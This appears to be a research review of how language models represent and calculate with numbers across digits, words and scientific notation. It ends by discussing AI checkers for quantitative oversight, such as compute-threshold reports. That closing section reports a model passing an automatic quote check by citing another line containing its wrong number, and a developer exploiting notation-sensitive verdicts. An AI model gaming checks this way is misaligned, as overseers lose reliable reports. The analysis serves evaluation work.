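The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same pattern for text and images, but along different directions. Part of this pattern is separate from the information about which digit the model is about to write. When two answers had the same first digit, swapping the components that the output layer doesn't use to choose that digit left the first digit unchanged but changed the second as intended in 77.6% of cases.

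Because the pictures contained ordinary digits, the study changed the medium but not the notation. The hidden states came from just before the answer, so they concern the result rather than the numbers in the question. Still, the study shows that "shared" needs a precise meaning, because two codes can have the same geometry even if a component that reads one would misread the other. The researchers calculated the rotation themselves, so its success doesn't show that the model performs one.

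The evidence across languages is less direct. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that sums in digits and the same sums in English words have similar hidden states in a model's middle layers. When Llama 3 is about to produce a number in digits, its hidden states also pass through the region associated with English number words. But the states could be similar because the sums are similar, even if the model has no common scale for size. No one appears to have tested whether a size probe trained on number words in one language works on number words in another.

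### The gap between probes and answers

Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which of the two numbers was larger. They compared these probes with the models' own answers, given after one worked example. The table also shows the models' accuracy after two kinds of fine-tuning (further training) on the same task.

| Model | Answers | Probe | Answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with a probe |
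|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

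GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 mini 92.1%. Researchers can't probe these models because OpenAI doesn't publish their internal values.

Comparing the probes with the models' answers is uneven, because the probes were trained on 8,000 labelled pairs and the models saw one example. After ordinary fine-tuning of the models on the same pairs, the average gap shrank from 39 percentage points to about 5, and Llama 3.1 did better than its probe. The models evidently contained the information needed to learn the task, but the original gap doesn't show that they had already computed the answers.

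### Does the information arrive too late?

Yuchi and colleagues suggest that size may become readable too late in the model for the steps that depend on it. Probes for size became accurate only after several layers, and probes for the comparison became accurate later still. In a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a comparison step in the middle of the model can't use a quantity that first appears near the top.

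The researchers also averaged the probes' performance over the first three layers of each model. Performance was still low in these layers, but models whose probes did better there gave more right answers. This fits the timing explanation, but it is weak evidence with only seven models. A generally stronger model could have better early representations and also be better at following the prompt.

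Activation patching could test whether the model fails because information about a number's size becomes available too late. Researchers could copy the hidden state for 5.7 × 10² from a late layer, where a probe can read the number's size, into an earlier layer. If the model then compared the numbers correctly, timing was probably the problem. If it still failed, the earlier layers might not be able to use the information in that form.

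### Does the probe make the comparison itself?

A probe at the end of the question may find the larger number even if the model has not compared them. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, showed how this could happen in Qwen2.5 7B, using pairs of two-digit numbers in ordinary digits. In layer 14, an attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The hidden state x then contains both sizes, along two nearly perpendicular directions:

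x ≈ f(a) v₁ + f(b) v₂

Here a and b are the numbers, and f is a scale that rises with size. In the simplest case, f is the same for both numbers, and the directions v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular. A probe with weights v₁ − v₂ then does the subtraction itself, giving f(a) − f(b), which is positive whenever a is larger.

Neurons in layer 14 of the model then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results. Changing the two sizes had much less effect on the answer when Hindupur and colleagues held 12 of these neurons at their original values. This is good evidence that the model uses size to compare numbers, at least when they are written in ordinary digits.

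If a model encoded size along a different direction for each notation, a probe could still identify the larger number by adding the values along both directions for the first number and subtracting those for the second. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has a shared code or that it has already compared the numbers.

Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence that the models do more than store the sizes of the two numbers. When the researchers compared the numbers using a separate size probe for each, accuracy fell to chance for numbers within about 15% of each other. In four of the seven models, probes trained on the comparison itself did much better, and they also beat probes trained to predict the ratio. The researchers infer that these four models make the comparison internally. But training may also have made the comparison probes more sensitive to close pairs, since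 they had to find the boundary between larger and smaller, while ratio probes had to fit the whole range.

The pairs may have made the task too easy. The researchers generated them separately for each length, so both numbers in a pair presumably had the same number of digits. A probe could then tell that 580 is larger than 5.7 × 10² by comparing only the leading digits, 58 and 57, rather than the quantities. Pairs such as 9.1 × 10² and 1,200 would prevent this, because the smaller number has the larger leading digit.

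### Did the example mislead the models?

Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, whatever the two numbers were, which gives about 50% accuracy however well they represent size. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the worked example, Llama 2 switched to the first number, so it always chose the position that held the right answer in the example. Mistral and the DeepSeek model based on Llama did this to a lesser extent, and the swap barely affected GPT-4.1. The appendix says that the original example had the right answer second, but the printed prompt has it first.

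*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that a model can contain information about whether a conclusion is valid but still give the same answer every time. Qwen3 0.6B was asked whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it always answered yes, although half were invalid. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe of the model's internal state could identify the valid one 96% of the time.

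Most of this information had reached the model's output. The model always scored "yes" above "no", but the gap was larger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples raised it to 82%, mainly by removing the bias toward "yes".

Llama 2 and Mistral may have had a similar bias towards one position. Researchers could check by measuring each model's scores for both numbers and correcting for its average preference for one position. If the corrected scores favoured the larger number, the comparison would have affected the output after all.

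Every model in Yuchi and colleagues' tests did better with more examples, though adding more than about five helped little. In these prompts, the right answer alternated between first and second place, which removed the position bias in Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, but not in the DeepSeek model based on Llama. The smaller models still scored close to chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 75 to 85%. None of the examples contained such a close pair, and the researchers used the same examples for every question.

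The misleading example therefore explains much of the low accuracy in the weakest models, but not the failures on close pairs after five examples. Those failures could come from late or imprecise information about size, or from a comparison step that doesn't work across notations. The results can't separate these causes, because Yuchi and colleagues did not change the hidden states while the models answered.

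### What the fine-tuning shows

Instead, the researchers fine-tuned the models with a second objective. Besides learning to write the right answer, each model had to make a probe's prediction of the larger number more accurate:

total loss = answer loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The probe read the hidden states 90% of the way up the model, but training could also change earlier layers. Adding the second objective raised average accuracy from 91.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.8%. It removed more than two thirds of the remaining errors in three models, made almost no difference to Llama 2, and slightly lowered Llama 3.1's score. That drop was 10 of 1,600 test questions, so it could easily be chance.

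The experiment doesn't show that a better shared code for size improves comparisons, although Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge of numbers causes better answers. The probe's labels marked which number was larger, so the second objective gave the models more training on the comparison they had to make. Training a probe to predict each number's size did not help, and the researchers think this is because the size probes were already very accurate.

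*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes extra training that made the last digit of a sum much easier for probes to read, but the models still did not reliably extend addition to longer numbers. The failure may not have come from the addition procedure alone, because the task also requires the model to handle longer numerals.

### Larger models and models that reason

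Some newer models handle scientific notation well in word problems. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave four models 1,000 additions of large volumes, first in ordinary digits and then in scientific notation, such as 8.23 × 10³ for 8,230. He tested one model in two compressed versions. The models could write out their working, but only OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used a separate reasoning mode.

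| Model | Loss of accuracy with scientific notation |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | None |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B, two versions | 9.6 and 11.3 points |

The original scoring program made the losses look much larger because it rejected correct answers written in the form 8.23 × 10³. A limit on response length may also have caused some of Qwen's remaining failures. Number words barely reduced the models' accuracy, but the test used them only for multipliers from 2 to 12.

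Accuracy this high makes it unlikely that the models often misread scientific notation, but it doesn't show that they use a shared code, because they may have converted the numbers to ordinary digits first. The problems also didn't ask for comparisons, so the accuracy doesn't directly confirm or contradict the results for 5.7 × 10² and 580.

Comparing measurements in different units is a closer parallel, because a model has to combine each numeral with its unit, much as it combines 5.7 with 10². *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that Qwen3 4B became less accurate as the measurements got closer in size. Changing "cm" to "centimeter" affected overall accuracy but not this pattern.

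The paper also examined the written reasoning of a Qwen3 4B model trained to reason before answering. The model sometimes converted the units in both directions, but when the measurements were far apart, it might just write that one was clearly larger. Even a model that can convert exactly may therefore rely on a rough sense of size when the comparison is easy.

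## Is the calculation itself shared across formats?

A model could store size the same way for every notation and still use a separate procedure for adding in each, like the toy model that bypasses its shared code. To check, researchers have to find the parts of a model that add and then test whether the same parts work in other settings. Most have changed the problem format, for example from an equation to a word problem, but kept the numbers in digits.

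### Adding with many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 complete equations such as "226 − 68 =". It uses problems in which each number, including the answer, is a single token.

In Llama 3 8B, neurons in the first layer add information about each number to its hidden state. One is active for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. A third is active for numbers near 17 or 170, which share their leading digits but differ in size. Attention heads, the units that move information between positions, then copy the relevant information to the equals sign. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication took 20.

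Neurons in the second half of the network then select the answer, each following a partial rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to a certain remainder, to a digit pattern such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place, or to two equal numbers.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons relevant to the problems it got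 wrong gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a general algorithm. However, partial rules can add up to an algorithm if they are organised well. In GPT-2 XL, for example, long and short waves together single out one answer. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, the company behind the study of calendar problems, describes addition in Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, with a small separate sum for each periodic feature.

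The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in that model fall into groups, one for each period. Switching them off lowered addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the same layer left it at 86%. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Without these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers in questions about months.

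All the models in both studies can encode several digits as one token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with a separate token for each digit might add differently.

### Two paths through 36 + 59

Anthropic researchers found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which trains a more interpretable replacement for a model's MLPs. The replacement is made of features, units that often have a recognisable meaning, and researchers can trace how these features influence one another on a given prompt. To see what each feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

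For 36 + 59, the model follows two paths at the same time:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combine the numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The rough path doesn't have to be exact, because 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit path needs only a memorised table of one-digit sums. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The features they found behind the answer 95 were the same as for the bare sum, and didn't match that procedure.

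The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements that each took 38 or 39 minutes, it was active where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and the model had to predict the ending minute, 45. It was also active in a table where a cost rose by about $9,000, from $26,880 to $35,820.

The most informative example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume dates from 1960, so the model can find the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. The text doesn't contain 1959, so the model has to recall information about the journal's age. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses this feature to add.

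The features for an addition can also contribute to a longer calculation. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

These cases are good evidence that Claude's addition features don't depend on the equation format, and that a number in the sum can come from memory. The evidence on notation is weaker, because the volume number and the answer were both in digits. The researchers found the examples by looking at texts in which the feature was active, which can show that a feature has many uses, but not how often Claude adds in some other way.

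### Choosing the operation before calculating

In a word problem, the model also has to work out which operation to use. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined this step in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (CoT is chain of thought, or written step-by-step reasoning). They used short problems in which, for example, someone has 5 items and either buys 3 more or eats 3.

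In Llama 3 8B, information about the operation reaches the final position in layers 13 and 14, the numbers reach it in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation begins in layer 18. This agrees well with the other studies of Llama models. Nikankin and colleagues found that attention heads in layers 15 and 16 copy the two numbers, and Feucht and colleagues found the addition neurons in layer 18.

Because the operation arrives before the numbers, Cheng and colleagues could copy it without them. In one example, the source problem called for 5 + 3 and the target problem for 11 − 7. Copying the state from layer 14 of the source to the target made the answer 18 more likely. Since 18 is 11 + 7, the model had applied the source's operation to the target's numbers. Copying the state from layer 18 instead produced 8, the source's answer.

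The researchers also used source problems with letters in place of numbers. When they copied the state from a problem whose answer was x − y into a run on 5 + 3, the model came to favour 2 over 8. The source contained no numbers, so the effect must have come from the operation. The effect was almost as strong when the two problems were worded differently, and it also appeared with multiplication and division.

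This is strong evidence for a shared representation of the operation. The copied state never contained the answer 2 or 18, so the model had to calculate it. But a model could represent the abstract idea of subtraction the same way in every problem and still represent 580 and "five hundred and eighty" differently.

Choosing an operation and calculating also differ in how much they benefit from written reasoning. Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and three Qwen2.5 models on school-level problems. Reasoning step by step raised average accuracy by 58.7 percentage points when the models evaluated a given expression, but by only 6.7 points when they turned a problem with letters in place of numbers into an expression. A wrong answer to a word problem may therefore come from the arithmetic even if the model has understood the problem.

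### The same neurons in equations, word problems and code

The format of a problem can greatly change a model's accuracy even when the numbers stay the same. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, up to 2,520 multiplications in each format. The largest model answered 75.4% correctly when they were written as equations, 96.9% as Python code and 65.3% as word problems. The researchers wanted to know whether these gaps arise because the model uses different neurons for each format.

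For each format and operation, they took 100 problems that the model had answered correctly and looked for the neurons that influenced its answers most. They estimated each neuron's influence with a fast approximation and kept 2,000 candidates per layer. They then patched the candidates one at a time and kept the 200 with the largest effect in each layer from layer 16 onwards. A neuron counted as shared if it was among the final 200 in its layer for all three formats.

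In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three lists for addition shared 784 neurons, about a quarter of each list. Three random lists of this length would share less than one neuron on average. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most influential neurons in each layer.

To test whether the shared neurons were sufficient, the researchers replaced the activity of all the other neurons in these layers with its average over many problems. In addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the right answer's score relative to the highest-scoring answer. Multiplication and division required more neurons. They then replaced only the shared neurons' activity to test whether those neurons were necessary. The right answer's relative score dropped quickly, whereas replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

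The relative score is more forgiving than accuracy. If the right answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the relative score is 0.95, but the model still gives the wrong answer. The tests also left attention and all the earlier layers intact, so they don't show that the model reads numbers and moves them to the final position in the same way in each format. Those steps may well differ between formats. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues in which a small set of attention connections could handle bare sums but failed on word problems and code.

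### Do shared neurons have the same role?

A neuron could be important in all three formats but do something different in each. Naganna and colleagues therefore labelled every shared neuron by the kinds of rule it followed, such as a range of results or a digit pattern in one of the numbers. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had the same labels in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations.

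This is far more agreement than chance would produce. When the researchers shuffled the labels for addition, only about 5% matched exactly. Exact matching is also a strict test, because many neurons have several labels, and a neuron with two labels in equations but only one of them in code doesn't count as a match. On average, any two formats shared about 75% of a neuron's labels.

In another respect, the comparison is lenient because the labels are broad categories. A neuron that favoured results near 150 in equations and near 400 in code would have the same label in both. Together, these figures suggest the neurons have similar roles across formats, but they don't show that each neuron applies the same rule.

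### Does the copied activity contain the answer?

Naganna and colleagues looked for problems that the model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong as an equation. They copied the activity of the shared neurons at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activity came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when it came from code. Copying random neurons corrected almost none of the errors.

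The researchers conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. But the copied activity may have contained the right answer, which the successful run had already worked out. Suppose the model solves 36 + 59 as a word problem but answers 85 when given the equation. Copying over the activity of neurons that indicate "the sum is between 90 and 99" and "the sum ends in 5" would produce 95, even if the model used none of these neurons when it tried to solve the equation itself.

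The details of the experiment make this likely. The copied activity came from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could recover the answer in more than half of cases from layer 19. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 79% of the labels for shared addition neurons in equations described the result, and most of the rest described the numbers in the problem. The transfers are therefore good evidence that the model represents results the same way in each format, but much weaker evidence that it calculates them the same way.

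The study's methods include a control in which the copied activity comes from a problem with different numbers. If the activity contains the answer, copying it from 12 + 30 into 36 + 59 should make the model output 42. If the model output 95 instead, the copied neurons would be supplying something more general, such as a signal to do arithmetic. But Naganna and colleagues report results only for matching numbers and for random neurons.

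Another control would use different numbers with the same sum, such as 40 + 55. If this problem corrected 36 + 59 as often as a matching problem did, the shared sum alone would be enough to explain the corrections.

The overlap and necessity results don't have this problem, because they don't involve copying a right answer from one format to another. They remain the study's best evidence for shared calculation.

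### Prose, mathematics and code

*Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) looked for a more general kind of sharing in five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. Yuan and Su wrote examples of 18 kinds of reasoning, four of them arithmetic, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a list of structured steps. They copied the hidden state at the last token from one version of an example into another. The table shows how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, with the range across the five models.

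| Copied from | Copied to | Tokens that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| English | Mathematical notation | 65–73% |
| English | Chinese | 27–50% |
| English | Python | 16–22% |
| Python | Mathematical notation | 14–35% |

Yuan and Su attribute the poor match between English and Python to the fact that English describes the reasoning while Python gives a procedure for it. A simpler explanation is that the text after a line of code tends to differ from the text after an English sentence, whatever the reasoning. English also matched mathematical notation better than it matched Chinese, although English and Chinese both describe the reasoning in prose. The measure therefore probably reflects what kind of text comes next as well as how the model reasons.

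This result doesn't contradict the large overlap that Naganna and colleagues found between code and other formats. They studied neurons just before a numerical answer, where the next token should be the same in every format.

Yuan and Su also isolated ten directions that distinguish the 18 kinds of reasoning regardless of how the examples are written. Copying only these directions left 90 to 96% of the top tokens unchanged, compared with 44 to 56% when they copied the whole state. They take this as evidence that the directions carry reasoning that is compatible across formats. But copying ten random directions left about 99% unchanged, so a high score can mean either that the directions are compatible or that they have little effect on the output. A stronger test would copy the ten directions from an example of a different kind of reasoning and check whether the output changed as predicted.

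The directions also contain little information about particular numbers, because the researchers found them by averaging over examples with different numbers. They might distinguish a problem about remainders from one about proportions, but they wouldn't show how the model represents 47.

### Number words in calendar problems

The studies of word problems and code do not show whether the calculation is shared across notations, because they kept their numbers in digits. De Varda and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy with number words, so it is risky to assume that the calculation is shared.

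The calendar problems come closer to testing this. In questions such as "What month is six months after August?", the number of months is written as a word, while the plain sums Feucht and colleagues compared them with used digits. The transfers between "6 + 8" and "six months after August" therefore involved a change of notation as well as a change between numbers and month names.

The individual neurons also behaved similarly. One neuron responded in much the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. Its period is 10, so it responds alike to 6 and 16, and to 7 and 17. By the researchers' measure, 16 neurons were important for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28 important for addition.

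But the neurons responded to the numbers somewhat differently. Each neuron in Llama has two input vectors and multiplies what they detect. In the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one vector that detected the starting point and another that detected the number of steps. In ordinary sums, both vectors detected both numbers in all 28 neurons. So the model may use the same neurons to calculate the sum even when the numbers reach them in different forms.

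The questions differed from the sums in both notation and format, so the study can't fully separate the two. It also tested only one model, on small numbers. Llama may have a shared code for "six" and 6, which often appear in similar contexts in its training data, but not for "five hundred and eighty" and 580.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed only the notation and then traced the calculation. A direct test would use the same bare sum in three notations, such as "36 + 59 =", "thirty-six plus fifty-nine equals" and "३६ + ५९ =" in Devanagari digits. The model should answer in ordinary digits each time, so that difficulty with writing the answer doesn't affect the results. Llama 3.3 70B would suit this test because researchers can change its internal values and it could translate Devanagari numerals reliably.

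The first step would be to copy one number instead of the result. For example, researchers could take the hidden state at the last token of "thirty-six" in "thirty-six plus fifty-nine equals" and copy it to the position of 21 in "21 + 17 =". They would do this in a layer before attention collects the numbers for the sum. If the addition used the copied quantity, the answer would be 36 + 17 = 53, which is not the answer to either original problem. The copied state can't contain the source's answer, because "fifty-nine" comes later in the prompt.

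If the model adds along separate paths for rough size and last digit, as Claude does, the answer could also reveal that only one path is shared:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 53 | The addition can use both the size and the last digit of "thirty-six" |
| 48 or 58 | It uses the size of 36 but the last digit of 21 |
| 33 or 43 | It uses the last digit of 36 but the size of 21 |
| 38 | The copied state has no effect on the sum |

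Researchers should first run the test with 36 in digits, to confirm that copying at this position works. They should also try several layers, since a model may need more layers to assemble a quantity from words than from a single token. If the answer remained 38 whichever layer they used, the model might still represent the two notations with the same geometry but along different directions, as Gemma 4 does for typed and pictured numbers.

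The second step would repeat the search for shared neurons, using the three notations instead of the three formats. If switching off the neurons that matter for sums in digits also disrupted sums in words and in Devanagari, the notations would depend on the same neurons. A reading task would show whether those neurons calculate or only recognise numbers. If the model could still convert "thirty-six" to 36 with them switched off but could no longer add it to 59, they would be part of the calculation.

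## When can AI be trusted to check quantities?

Quantitative oversight means checking reported numbers and what follows from them. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts add up, an inspector checks whether a measurement exceeds a legal limit, and a safety researcher checks whether a model's evaluation score is high enough to require extra precautions. A language model doing this work will be given the same quantity in different notations.

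Suppose a rule applies to AI training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). A developer reports a run of 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations in one document and 94 septillion in another. A septillion is 10²⁴, so the two figures are equal, and the run is 6% below the threshold. A reliable checker should conclude from either document that the rule does not apply.

It is safer to test an AI model in every notation it will have to check, because current evidence suggests that its representations of size are only partly shared across notations, and no one has traced whether the calculation is shared. If the model represents quantities the same way in every notation and calculates with that shared representation, someone could test thousands of comparisons in scientific notation, confirm separately that the model reads number words correctly, and expect it to handle 94 septillion. If its processing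 is tied to notation, those tests are little evidence about septillions. The tests should also score the model's answers rather than rely on a probe of its internal activations, because a probe can often identify the larger number even when the model answers incorrectly.

### The paired-notation test

A paired test puts the same case to the checker in two or more notations and counts how often the verdict changes. For two notations,

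change rate = (cases with different verdicts) / (all cases).

The table shows invented results for two checkers, each of which judged 100 training runs in scientific notation and again in words.

| Invented results | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both notations | 92 | 84 |
| Right only in scientific notation | 0 | 8 |
| Right only in words | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong in both notations | 8 | 0 |
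| Accuracy in each notation | 92% | 92% |
| Change rate | 0% | 16% |

Checker B changes its verdict with the notation in 16 cases, so a developer could get the preferred verdict in those cases by choosing how to write the number. Checker A is consistent but still wrong in 8 cases. An ordinary test would rate the two checkers as equally good and find no effect of notation in either. A test of consistency also needs cases on both sides of the limit and a count of right answers, because a checker that always answered "below the limit" would be perfectly consistent.

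Some models give different answers to the same prompt. Testers should therefore repeat some cases in the same notation and check whether verdicts change more often when the notation changes. If no verdict changes in 100 cases, the true change rate could still be about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases with no changes.

Many of the test cases should be close to the limit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* examined how Qwen3 4B compares lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Among close pairs, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while two simple cues explained 76%: which number is larger and which unit is larger. Similar cues conflict in the training example, because 9.4 is larger than 1 but the exponent 25 is smaller than 26. The study didn't include scientific notation,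 so we can only guess whether models make the same mistake there, but a paired test could check this.

### Paired results from real models

Atta-Duncan tested models on 3,600 short word problems. Each problem had a standard version and at least one other, with the quantities rewritten as fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or smaller units. The models solved 96.9 to 99.6% of the standard versions, but they solved every version of only 84.8 to 98.1% of the problems. When a model gave the same answer to all versions of a problem, that answer was almost always right. Models gave the same wrong answer to every version in at most 0.3% of problems.

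Atta-Duncan tested whether disagreement between versions of a problem could serve as an alarm while a checker is at work. The test used 120 of the problems, with three versions of each and a majority vote. Over 1,200 trials, the versions disagreed 122 times, but the method's answer was right in 121 of these. Three rewordings that left the numerals alone disagreed only 15 times. The problems were easy, so there were few errors to catch, and a harder set might produce fewer false alarms per error caught. On this evidence, paired notations are more useful for testing a checker before use than for monitoring it during use.

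In a more realistic setting, *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested models on fact-checking real claims with evidence, after altering the numbers. Rewriting a correct figure in words, such as "twelve" for 12, changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in 10 of 11 model settings. These are averages, though, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions could have cancelled out, as they do for checker B.

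Models had more trouble catching wrong figures that were written in words. The table shows how often models rejected a claim after the researchers replaced its correct figure with a wrong one.

| Model | Wrong figure in digits | Wrong figure in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 89.7% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.5% | 58.8% |
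| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 87.9% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 86.4% |

Some of the gap may come from the size of the errors rather than the notation. The wrong digits were random numbers of the same length, while the wrong words could be close to the original, such as "fifteen" for 12, and smaller errors may be harder to notice.

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro, still did slightly better on digits, catching 90% of the random digits and 86% of the wrong number words. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on altered claims. When trained on every kind of alteration except number words, it caught 98.6% of random digits but only 62.0% of wrong number words. When trained only on number words, it caught 97.2% of wrong number words and 96.8% of random digits.

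The training carried over much better from words to digits than from digits to words. This is probably because a model can often spot a wrong figure in digits by checking whether the same characters appear in the evidence. Matching characters doesn't work when the claim is in words and the evidence is in digits, so the model has to learn to connect the two. This is a reason to include mixed notations from the start when training a checker.

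### Errors in accounts and filings

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could find a single altered figure in a company's financial statements. In 9 of 14 runs, including those with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the models reported errors in at least 95% of the error-free statements. By contrast, the models in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) rarely flagged correct tables but struggled to identify and correct real errors.

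Most of the false alarms in Panda's study had little to do with arithmetic. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 41 of the 43 correct statements, and in 39 of these it had found a real difference that was not an error. For example, it added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and objected that total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference came from other assets that the simplified statement didn't list. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because it gave the models a checklist of simplified sums.

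Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, raised no false alarms and found all 62 altered figures that were visible in the statements. But some of those figures looked odd because of their format. For example, a 0.5% increase would turn $532 million into $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest, Claude found only 79% of them, so its perfect score had depended partly on how the numerals looked.

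Errors of unit and scale are particularly dangerous because the digits can be right. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten small open models to extract figures from company filings and quote the line that contained each one. An automatic check tested whether the quote was genuine and included the number, but 944 wrong answers passed. Of these, 57% had the wrong unit or scale, such as thousands instead of millions, and 30% came from the wrong column or period of the right line.

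The same error could occur with a report on training runs. If a column has the heading "operations (10²⁴)" and an entry of 94, a model that misses the heading can quote the 94 correctly and still get the quantity wrong. Nandula suggests that a stronger check would require models to also quote the column heading and the statement of units. In 30 of his questions, the page with the answer didn't state the units, but excluding those questions lowered the share of unit and scale errors only to 54%.

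Atta-Duncan found a similar weakness in Mistral Small 4. Its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when problems gave lengths or volumes in smaller units than the answer required. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. When asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, the model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but answered 3,630 metres. An error of one power of ten would turn 9.4 × 10²⁵ into 9.4 × 10²⁶ and put the training run far over the limit.

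It is less clear how common such errors are in science. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026), which used college-level problems, puts errors of more than a factor of 100 at 35.7% and attributes them to units or exponents. In *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test in condensed matter physics, each of 17 models made at most 6 errors of unit or dimension and between 123 and 325 errors in choosing or applying concepts. The first study sorted errors by size and the second by cause. A wrong formula can also produce an answer that is 100 times too large, so the 35.7% may include conceptual mistakes.

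### Written reasoning and conversion

Reasoning before answering reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. In Nandula's study, five of the ten models had a reasoning mode. Using it (or, for gpt-oss-20b, raising it from low to high) reduced the total number of wrong answers that passed the check from 427 to 243. It also made responses 8 to 67 times as long. Qwen3.5 9B often hit the length limit, and its overall accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6%.

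Telling the models that an answer had failed the check and asking them to try again was less useful. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check, and it clearly increased that number in four models. Nandula points out that a model can satisfy the check by finding another line that contains its wrong number. Feedback from an automatic check can therefore make errors harder to detect.

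Mistakes can also enter the reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted unit errors in models' written steps, which lowered accuracy by about 9% on average. Models often noticed and rechecked planted arithmetic errors, but unit errors tended to carry through to the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected. Some questions didn't state which unit the answer should use, so the average may overstate the harm.

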